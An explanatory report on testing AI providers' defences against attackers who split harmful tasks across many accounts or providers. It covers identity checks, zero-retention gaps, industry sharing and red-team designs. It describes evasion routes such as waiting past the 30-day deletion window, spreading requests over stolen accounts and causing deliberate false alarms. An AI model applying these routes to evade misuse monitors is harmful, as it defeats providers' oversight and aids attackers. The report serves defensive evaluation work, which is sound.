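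Many businesses use these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft rather than directly from the developer. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform, retained conversations stay in Amazon's or Google's systems, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic's cyber programme normally requires that people be able to review automated flags. Bedrock doesn't yet support this, so only Bedrock customers that Anthropic has exempted from data retention can currently join. An attacker with one account at Anthropic and another at a cloud company leaves evidence with both, and a cross-account monitor can combine it only if the two companies have arranged it.

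Under some customers' contracts, the provider keeps none of their conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safety checks for these customers evaluate each interaction on its own. A split task is therefore hardest to detect in the accounts with the strongest privacy terms. Anthropic deletes most covered conversations after 30 days, so an attacker who waited 31 days between requests would never have two unflagged requests stored at the same time. A monitor could still connect the requests if it kept summaries of them for longer.

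Both companies have designed systems to look for patterns in these accounts without letting their own staff read the conversations. OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, examines conversations that the customer stores, or that OpenAI stores under a key only the customer holds. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert and can act on it. Anthropic's system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, sends flags to the customer, whose staff investigate.

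Sending flags to the customer makes sense when a thief or a rogue employee is misusing the account. If the customer is the attacker, the flag reveals that someone has noticed. An attacking customer is less likely because Anthropic limits the scheme to eligible organisations and designed it with large banks and other established companies. Neither company says that its system compares one customer's conversations with another's. If the systems don't, someone with stolen credentials from three banks could ask for A at one, B at the second and C at the third, and each bank would see a single harmless question.

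Nobody monitors an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer. In the experiments described earlier, an attacker who had a strong open-weight model gained little or nothing on some tasks by also using a guarded one. As open-weight models improve, identity checks will prevent less harm on those tasks but will burden honest customers as much as before.

### Sharing evidence between companies

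The NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillers deliberately spread their work over several providers. Companies can counter this by sharing what they find. The main channel for doing so is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols.

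A list of jailbreaks helps when an attacker reuses a prompt at another company, but it wouldn't include the ordinary questions that make up a split request. To connect those questions, companies would have to share evidence about accounts, such as addresses or payment details. Some sharing is already happening for distillation. Anthropic said in its February announcement that it was giving technical indicators to other labs, cloud providers and authorities. In April 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were sharing information on distillation through the Forum, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while the other two companies and the Forum declined to comment.

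American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. An article in Just Security argues that fear of this law discourages useful cooperation, citing the response to distillation. It also notes that SpaceXAI and smaller companies are not members of the Forum. The Forum says its procedures ensure antitrust compliance, and the exchanges over distillation suggest that the law hasn't stopped cooperation altogether. The risk probably depends on what the companies share. A warning about a new jailbreak has little effect on competition. But if three companies with most of a market agreed to refuse a list of customers that included rival AI labs, it could look like a boycott.

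Privacy law also limits what companies can share. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a network address can count as personal data, so a company needs a legal basis for passing it on. Preventing fraud can be one, but the company has to show that the sharing is necessary. Sharing a hundred addresses that belong to a known proxy network would be much easier to justify than sharing the records of everyone who asked about A.

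Passport checks don't fill the gap between companies either. Anthropic promises to share identity data only with its fraud-prevention partners or where a valid legal process requires it, so someone it bans can try to verify with OpenAI. OpenAI also uses Persona, which may therefore hold the same person's documents for both companies and could in principle notice the match. But Anthropic's contracts allow its partners to use the data only for verification and fraud prevention, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says that Persona makes such comparisons.

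### Is there a legal duty to check customers?

Banks in most countries have to verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. People who want similar rules for AI use the banks' term, "know your customer". In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers and report some who train large AI models. The proposal covered renting computers, not using a chatbot. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

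China already imposes a broader duty through its 2023 rules on "deep synthesis", which cover text generators. Providers must verify users' real identities, for example through a phone or ID number. Critics of identity checks in other countries fear rules that, like China's, cover the whole public.

The programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic are largely company policy. The companies set the conditions by contract and can change them. Anthropic says identity checks also help it comply with "legal obligations", but does not name any. A rejected applicant can appeal or reapply under the company's rules, but no regulator is dedicated to such decisions.

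### The case against identity checks

People ask chatbots about illnesses, violent partners and political opinions. A record connecting those questions to a passport could do serious harm if it leaked or if a government demanded it. Anthropic's privacy policy covers images of the user's ID and face, the ID number and the date of birth, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. Keeping the images at Persona, a separate company, separates them from the conversations, but a court could order both companies to hand over their records.

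The checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic rejects digital IDs and temporary paper documents, so a refugee with provisional papers may fail the identity check. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Its academic plan for GPT-Rosalind accepts only laboratories at American universities, which leaves out a virologist in Nairobi unless her institution has a business agreement with the company. Security keys cost money, and a user who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently.

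Companies also make mistakes when they verify users and ban accounts. OpenAI removed some people's Daybreak access because of a fault in its own verification process, apologised, and told them to apply again with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff can't overrule a failed check or explain the reason for it. In the second half of 2024, about 4% of appeals against Anthropic's bans succeeded. Nearly all the bans may have been right, or people may have had trouble proving their innocence without knowing the evidence against them. Only about one banned account in thirty led to an appeal, so the success rate is weak evidence about the rest.

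Defenders of the checks reply that most users never face them. Programmers don't need to join Anthropic's cyber programme to review code or fix known flaws. If ten million users each took ten minutes to prove their identity, they would spend about 1.7 million hours in total, so it makes sense to ask only the few who want risky capabilities. But Anthropic also reserves the right to demand ID in "routine platform integrity checks", which could affect anyone.

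The better argument for these checks is that they can give people more access. Without them, a provider that worries about biological weapons has to refuse virologists along with attackers. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers, and vetted access at least lets those researchers avoid it. People who can't pass the checks still face refusals, and a provider may feel freer to refuse even more once its most important customers have an exemption.

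Cryptography offers a partial way out. A trusted body, such as a passport office, could check a person once and put a secret number $s$ on that person's phone. To open an account with provider $v$, the phone would compute a pseudonym

$$p = F(s, v)$$

and prove that it had done so correctly, without revealing $s$ or the person's name. The function $F$ always gives the same result for the same person and provider, so the provider would recognise anyone who tried to open a second account or return after a ban. A different provider would get a different pseudonym, so the two couldn't combine their records to follow one person.

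That last property protects both honest users and an attacker who asks for A at one company and B at another. The scheme wouldn't help people without documents, and someone could still rent out a phone. But it would give a provider most of the linkage it needs among its own accounts without revealing who anyone is. By contrast, Anthropic's present procedure requires users to show their face and a physical document, and doesn't accept digital credentials.

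## How could red-teaming test for coordination?

To test for coordination, organisers must let red-teamers work through many accounts and then judge the combined results. Brown and colleagues ran the fullest published exercise of this kind in 2026, against their own cross-account monitor. It involved no paying customers, and a new account apparently cost the red-teamers nothing. Other designs fill some of these gaps but are slower, more expensive or harder to get permission for.

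| Design | Does the attacker react to refusals? | Other users | Price of losing an account | Who looks for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise on a test copy of the service | Yes | None, or simulated ones | None | Software |
| Replay of a staged campaign | Only with requests prepared beforehand | Recorded | None, or a simulated one | Software |
| Exercise with penalties for bans | Yes | Usually none | Measured in time | Software |
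| Staged campaign on the live service | Yes | Real customers | Real | Software and investigators |

### Two months against one monitor

Six red-teamers attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, making over 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. That is about 190 IDs per person and more than 30 attacks per session, so an "attack" here must be closer to a single attempt than to a whole campaign. The red-teamers could see each request's suspiciousness score and the cluster it joined, and they could wipe their own copy of the monitor's memory and start again.

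The targets were hacking exercises that GPT-5.2 could solve and a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, generally could not, so a success gave the attacker real uplift.

The exercise exposed two weaknesses. Related parts of an attack could end up in separate clusters, which delayed the review that would have brought them together. Ambiguous requests stayed in the monitor's memory too long and caused a high rate of false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design to reduce both problems.

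A contest for the first jailbreak would probably have missed the false alarms. A safeguard without memory can't have this fault, and a grader who counts only prohibited answers doesn't check how harmless users are affected. The fault also matters for security, since an attacker might cause false alarms on purpose until the provider relaxes the monitor. Tests of a monitor with memory should therefore measure its errors on ordinary traffic throughout the attack.

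The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which a red-teamer split a task within one conversation. It also caught 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) in which a red-teamer tried to mislead the reviewing model with planted text. Catching all 29 split-task sessions doesn't prove that the monitor would catch every such session, because a monitor that missed one in ten would still have about a 5% chance of catching 29 in a row.

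Both of those attacks fit in one session. The traces jailbreakers left across accounts, mentioned earlier, were found only because the monitor's record continued when a red-teamer changed identity.

The number of IDs makes the exercise look larger than it was. Suppose that one skilled attacker in five would think of some particular way round the monitor. The chance that none of six people thinks of it is

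$$0.8^6 \approx 26\%,$$

whether they use six IDs or a thousand. As co-authors, the six may also have shared ideas, which would make the effective number smaller still. Their full view of the monitor compensates to some extent, as an ordinary attacker sees only whether the service answers.

A user ID on a test system also has no payment card, home network or history, so the exercise tested only whether software could connect requests by their content.

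### Replaying staged campaigns

Brown and colleagues measured their published catch rates by replay, having each monitor read recorded attacks mixed into recorded harmless traffic. A provider can use this method to give two monitors exactly the same test, or to repeat a test whenever it changes a setting. It could also draw the harmless traffic from its own logs, which would include the students, technicians and penetration testers whom public datasets mostly lack.

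Replays are easy to run, so the number of runs can overstate the amount of evidence. Fifty attacks replayed in five samples of traffic make 250 runs, but there are still only 50 attacks. If those attacks were independent, a catch rate of 65.8% would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The comparison between the two monitors is more precise, because both faced the same attacks. Sun and colleagues are stricter, calculating their main margins of error from 19 groups of related tasks, however many times they replay the tasks.

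The staged campaign also has to work as an attack. When Mehta and colleagues rebuilt their 24 campaigns, a second team member compared each reconstruction with its source. They also ran every set of reworded pieces, since a piece could become so mild that the model took no action. Without that check, a monitor might be penalized for missing an attack that would have failed anyway. They published the basic campaigns but give the hardened versions only to vetted researchers, a sensible compromise because attackers could also use the test set.

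The main weakness of a replay is that a recorded attacker can't react to a refusal and just continues with the next request. Sun and colleagues partly solved this by keeping four alternative requests in reserve for each piece, so that a blocked attacker could try again. In their simulations, an attacker with one fixed approach had a median success rate of 47.2%, while one that learned only from the service's refusals reached 99.4%. The simulated services did not change or remember earlier attempts, which favoured the learner. Still, a provider that replayed only the fixed approach would think it had stopped about half of the attacks, when an attacker who adapts might succeed nearly every time.

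Real traffic can also contain real campaigns. If the monitor finds one during a replay, the organisers will count it as a false alarm unless somebody checks, and checking means reading customers' conversations. The provider can limit the intrusion by having its own authorised staff run the replay and giving outside evaluators only the totals. The background traffic will also lack any conversation that the provider never stored or has already deleted, so the result won't apply to customers whose contracts forbid retention.

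### Counting the cost of a ban

A replay can't show how hard it is to replace a banned account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes a way to measure this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one is for an imaginary developer, so it describes a method but reports no test results.

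Clymer and colleagues divide the work between two red teams. In the main evaluation, when the developer would have banned a red-teamer, it tells them so and adds a penalty to the time they have spent, but leaves their account open. A second team tries to get past the identity checks, and its results determine the size of the penalty. They argue that if the developer really closed accounts throughout the evaluation, red-teamers would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results would vary more between runs.

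The rules let red-teamers split a harmful request into parts, use other AI models, buy jailbreaks on black markets, and submit extracts from any number of conversations. The grader scores the combined extracts from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an unguarded model's answer). Scoring them together fixes a serious fault of tests that grade each transcript alone. But red-teamers submit only what the guarded model wrote, so an attacker who leaves the openly malicious step to a weaker model, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, might score lower than the finished result deserves.

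The main result is a curve for each red-teamer that relates time spent to requests answered. Clymer and colleagues use these curves to estimate how much longer a harmful project would take. Let $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ be an attacker's chance of success after time $t$ with an unguarded model, and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ the chance with a guarded one. If the attacker would make $Q$ requests a day and needs extra time $E(r)$ to get $r$ requests past the safeguards, then

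$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

Suppose a project needs 50 requests and an attacker makes two a day. Without safeguards, it takes 25 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success after 65 days, and someone who gives up after two months never reaches it. To estimate risk from this, the developer also needs to know how many people try each year, how long they persist and how much damage a success would do. Clymer and colleagues call the result a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

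Bans add to $E(r)$. In the earlier example of 50 requests, each with a 2% chance of a flag and a ban, the attacker loses about one account on average. If replacing an account takes five days (an invented figure), bans add about five days to the project. If the service flagged 20% of requests, the attacker would lose 12 or 13 accounts, which would add about two months.

That arithmetic assumes that the attacker replaces accounts one at a time. If most of the five days is waiting for verification, an attacker can open a dozen accounts at once and still wait only five days. A group can also split the work. Clymer and colleagues consider only lone novices with less than $30,000, so organisers who want to test a group would have to draw one curve for a whole team with a shared pool of answers. They would also have to choose between counting the team's working hours, which affect whether attackers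 would bother, and calendar days, which measure how long the provider has to notice them.

Measuring bans separately also hides how they interact with a stateful monitor. In the main evaluation, the red-teamer keeps the same account, so the monitor's record of it grows. A real attacker who loses an account starts again with an empty record, unless the provider links the new account to the old one. A fixed time penalty represents neither case. A developer could use the cheaper design for most of its testing and add a smaller number of runs in which bans actually close accounts.

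The red team can't try illegal ways of getting accounts, such as using stolen identities, so Clymer and colleagues would have experts estimate how much time these would save. They also suggest that the developer needs to measure the cost of a ban only once for each set of identity checks. That seems optimistic, because the black-market price of a verified account can fall while the checks stay the same. They acknowledge that their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests can cause great harm. That difficulty applies here, since an attacker who wants A, B and C needs only three requests.

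The UK's AI Security Institute, where several of Clymer's co-authors work, gives similar guidance. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* distinguishes system safeguards, which stop a user from getting harmful help, from access safeguards, which keep attackers off the system. Developers may red-team all their safeguards together or one component at a time. The choice matters a lot for coordinated attacks, because an attacker with many accounts exploits the connection between the two kinds of safeguard. The identity check might stop most fake accounts, and the monitor might catch most split tasks that come from one account, but the few fake accounts that get through could be enough to defeat the monitor.

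The AI Security Institute also recommends that developers regularly reassess their safeguards after release. Clymer and colleagues propose that the red team keep working for as long as the model is available, and that the developer respond within a month to signs of rising risk. In a simulation with example figures, risk exceeded the developer's limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. That would give the developer enough time to respond if an attacker's project were slow, but not if it were quick.

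### A staged campaign on the live service

A provider would have to allow a staged attack on its real service to test everything from the sign-up page to the investigator's decision. A few managers would agree to the plan, but the provider's investigators would not know about it. An outside team would open accounts like any other customer and pursue a set goal. European banks already use tests of this kind under a framework that the European Central Bank published in 2018, in which testers attack a bank's live systems and only a small group inside the bank knows.

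The organisers could then record whether anyone noticed, how many of the team's accounts the investigators connected, and how many useful answers the team had collected by then. The last figure matters most for a task like A, B and C, because a ban after the third answer comes too late.

Red-teamers would need to stage many campaigns to estimate how often a provider catches them. Even if the provider caught 14 out of 20, its true catch rate for campaigns of that kind could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Staging even 20 would be a large undertaking if each had its own accounts, cards and working habits. Staged campaigns may also be harder or easier to detect than real ones. Testers have to stay within the law, so ten colleagues who pay with their own cards look like ten real people, whereas a criminal's stolen cards might set off a fraud check. But the colleagues may share an office network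 that a careful criminal would avoid.

Choosing the goal is also awkward. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, warns that realistic imitation of attackers can be dangerous or unethical. Brown and colleagues forbade practice hacking exercises in their tests, but doing so on a live service would also turn away the students who do them. The organisers need a goal that the service already forbids but that would hurt nobody if achieved, such as breaking into a computer the testers own.

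An investigator who wrongly links a staged account to a real customer might read that customer's conversations or close their account. The investigator might also report the testers to another AI company or to the police. Someone who knows about the exercise has to watch for these mistakes and be able to step in, and has to stop the exercise if it takes too much time away from real cases.

### Permission to break the rules

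A researcher who opens 30 accounts under different identities looks just like the people providers ban and, without the provider's consent, may be breaching its terms of service. Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that AI companies often claim to support independent research but don't clearly say when red-teaming would break their rules. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, had changed its terms to threaten account suspension or legal action over certain research, particularly into copyright. They also report that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, but many researchers still hesitated to test its models. Terms may have changed since then.

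Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or suspend people who do safety research in good faith. NIST recommends similar protection for researchers who follow the company's policy for disclosing flaws. It also suggests that developers consider waiving their terms of service and legal liability for red teams.

A provider's promise not to suspend accounts is very useful for most safety research, but it would spoil a test of coordination, because researchers can't measure how well bans work if the provider has promised not to ban them. The provider could instead ban the test accounts as usual, and promise not to suspend the researchers' own accounts or take legal action.

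Attackers might also try to claim a safe harbour after being caught, much as the GTG-1002 spies told Claude that they were doing defensive tests. Researchers could prove their good faith by submitting a plan beforehand that states the goal and lists the accounts. They could submit it to a few people at the provider or to an outside body. If an outside body held the plan, even the provider's managers wouldn't need to know when the test would start. But the provider would have to trust that body to reject bad applicants and to reveal the plan quickly if something went wrong.

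### Standards and laws

In its voluntary guidance, NIST comes close to recommending tests for coordination. It advises developers to check whether a well-resourced red team can reach a set goal in realistic conditions, and to compare the team's expertise, time and resources with a real attacker's. It also advises them to test their misuse detection periodically, including by red-teaming. A developer that took both recommendations seriously would probably test attacks from many accounts. But neither recommendation specifically mentions such attacks, so a developer could also satisfy both with a team that works one conversation at a time.

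The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing of the model. But account bans, identity checks and cross-account monitors are part of the service around the model, so a developer could test the model thoroughly without testing any of them.

There is also no agreed way to compare safeguards. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, today's evaluations concentrate on safeguards in the model itself and don't cover every other layer, including access controls and monitoring after release. GovAI, which researches AI policy, recommends that companies publish false positive rates on harmless prompts and separate results for each way they offer a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. Separate results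 would also help test for coordinated attacks, because an attacker can choose the platform where accounts are cheapest or monitoring is weakest.

### What a report should state

Even without a common standard, a company can describe its test well enough for others to judge it. Sun and colleagues list what anyone claiming success for a stateful monitor should disclose. The table applies their list to Brown and colleagues' work, and the last column combines the two-month exercise with the replay.

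| What to state | Why a reader needs it | The monitor tested in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The unit over which the monitor adds up evidence | An attack spread over several units may escape | Clusters of similar requests, from all accounts |
| Why that unit follows the attacker | Strangers can resemble one another, and one attacker's requests can differ | Parts of one attack tend to carry traces of the same target |
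| What the attacker does after a block | A second attempt may get through | Red-teamers could adapt, but the recorded attacks could not |
| The cost of a new identity or another attempt | Cheap accounts make bans weak | Apparently nothing |
| Errors on matched benign requests | The monitor may work by refusing everyone who asks | The published rate covers coding and web-browsing agents in general |

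The first two items would also reveal a common weakness in claims about account-level monitoring. If a monitor adds up evidence separately for each account, its developer has to explain why an attacker would stay on one account. Sometimes there is a good reason, such as an identity check that takes weeks to pass. Without such a reason, a high catch rate on single accounts provides little evidence about coordinated attacks.

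Companies could publish all five items without giving away their thresholds. They should also state how many people and how many different campaigns took part, so that readers don't mistake 1,159 user IDs for 1,159 attackers. And they should report failures to meet their own limits. Sun and colleagues did this when a setting they had chosen in advance refused too many harmless requests in the final test. They published the excess and left the setting unchanged.

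No exercise can show how common real campaigns are. Sun and colleagues point out that public data don't show which accounts belong together or who combines the answers, and a provider's own records may not show this either. The share of staged campaigns caught in a live exercise can be used to estimate the number of real ones only if both are equally easy to catch. Suppose a provider catches 14 of 20 staged campaigns, or 70%, and 70 real ones over the same period. That would mean there were 100 real campaigns if they were as easy to catch as the staged ones, but 200 if they were half as easy to catch, and the provider would have no way to tell which figure was right.
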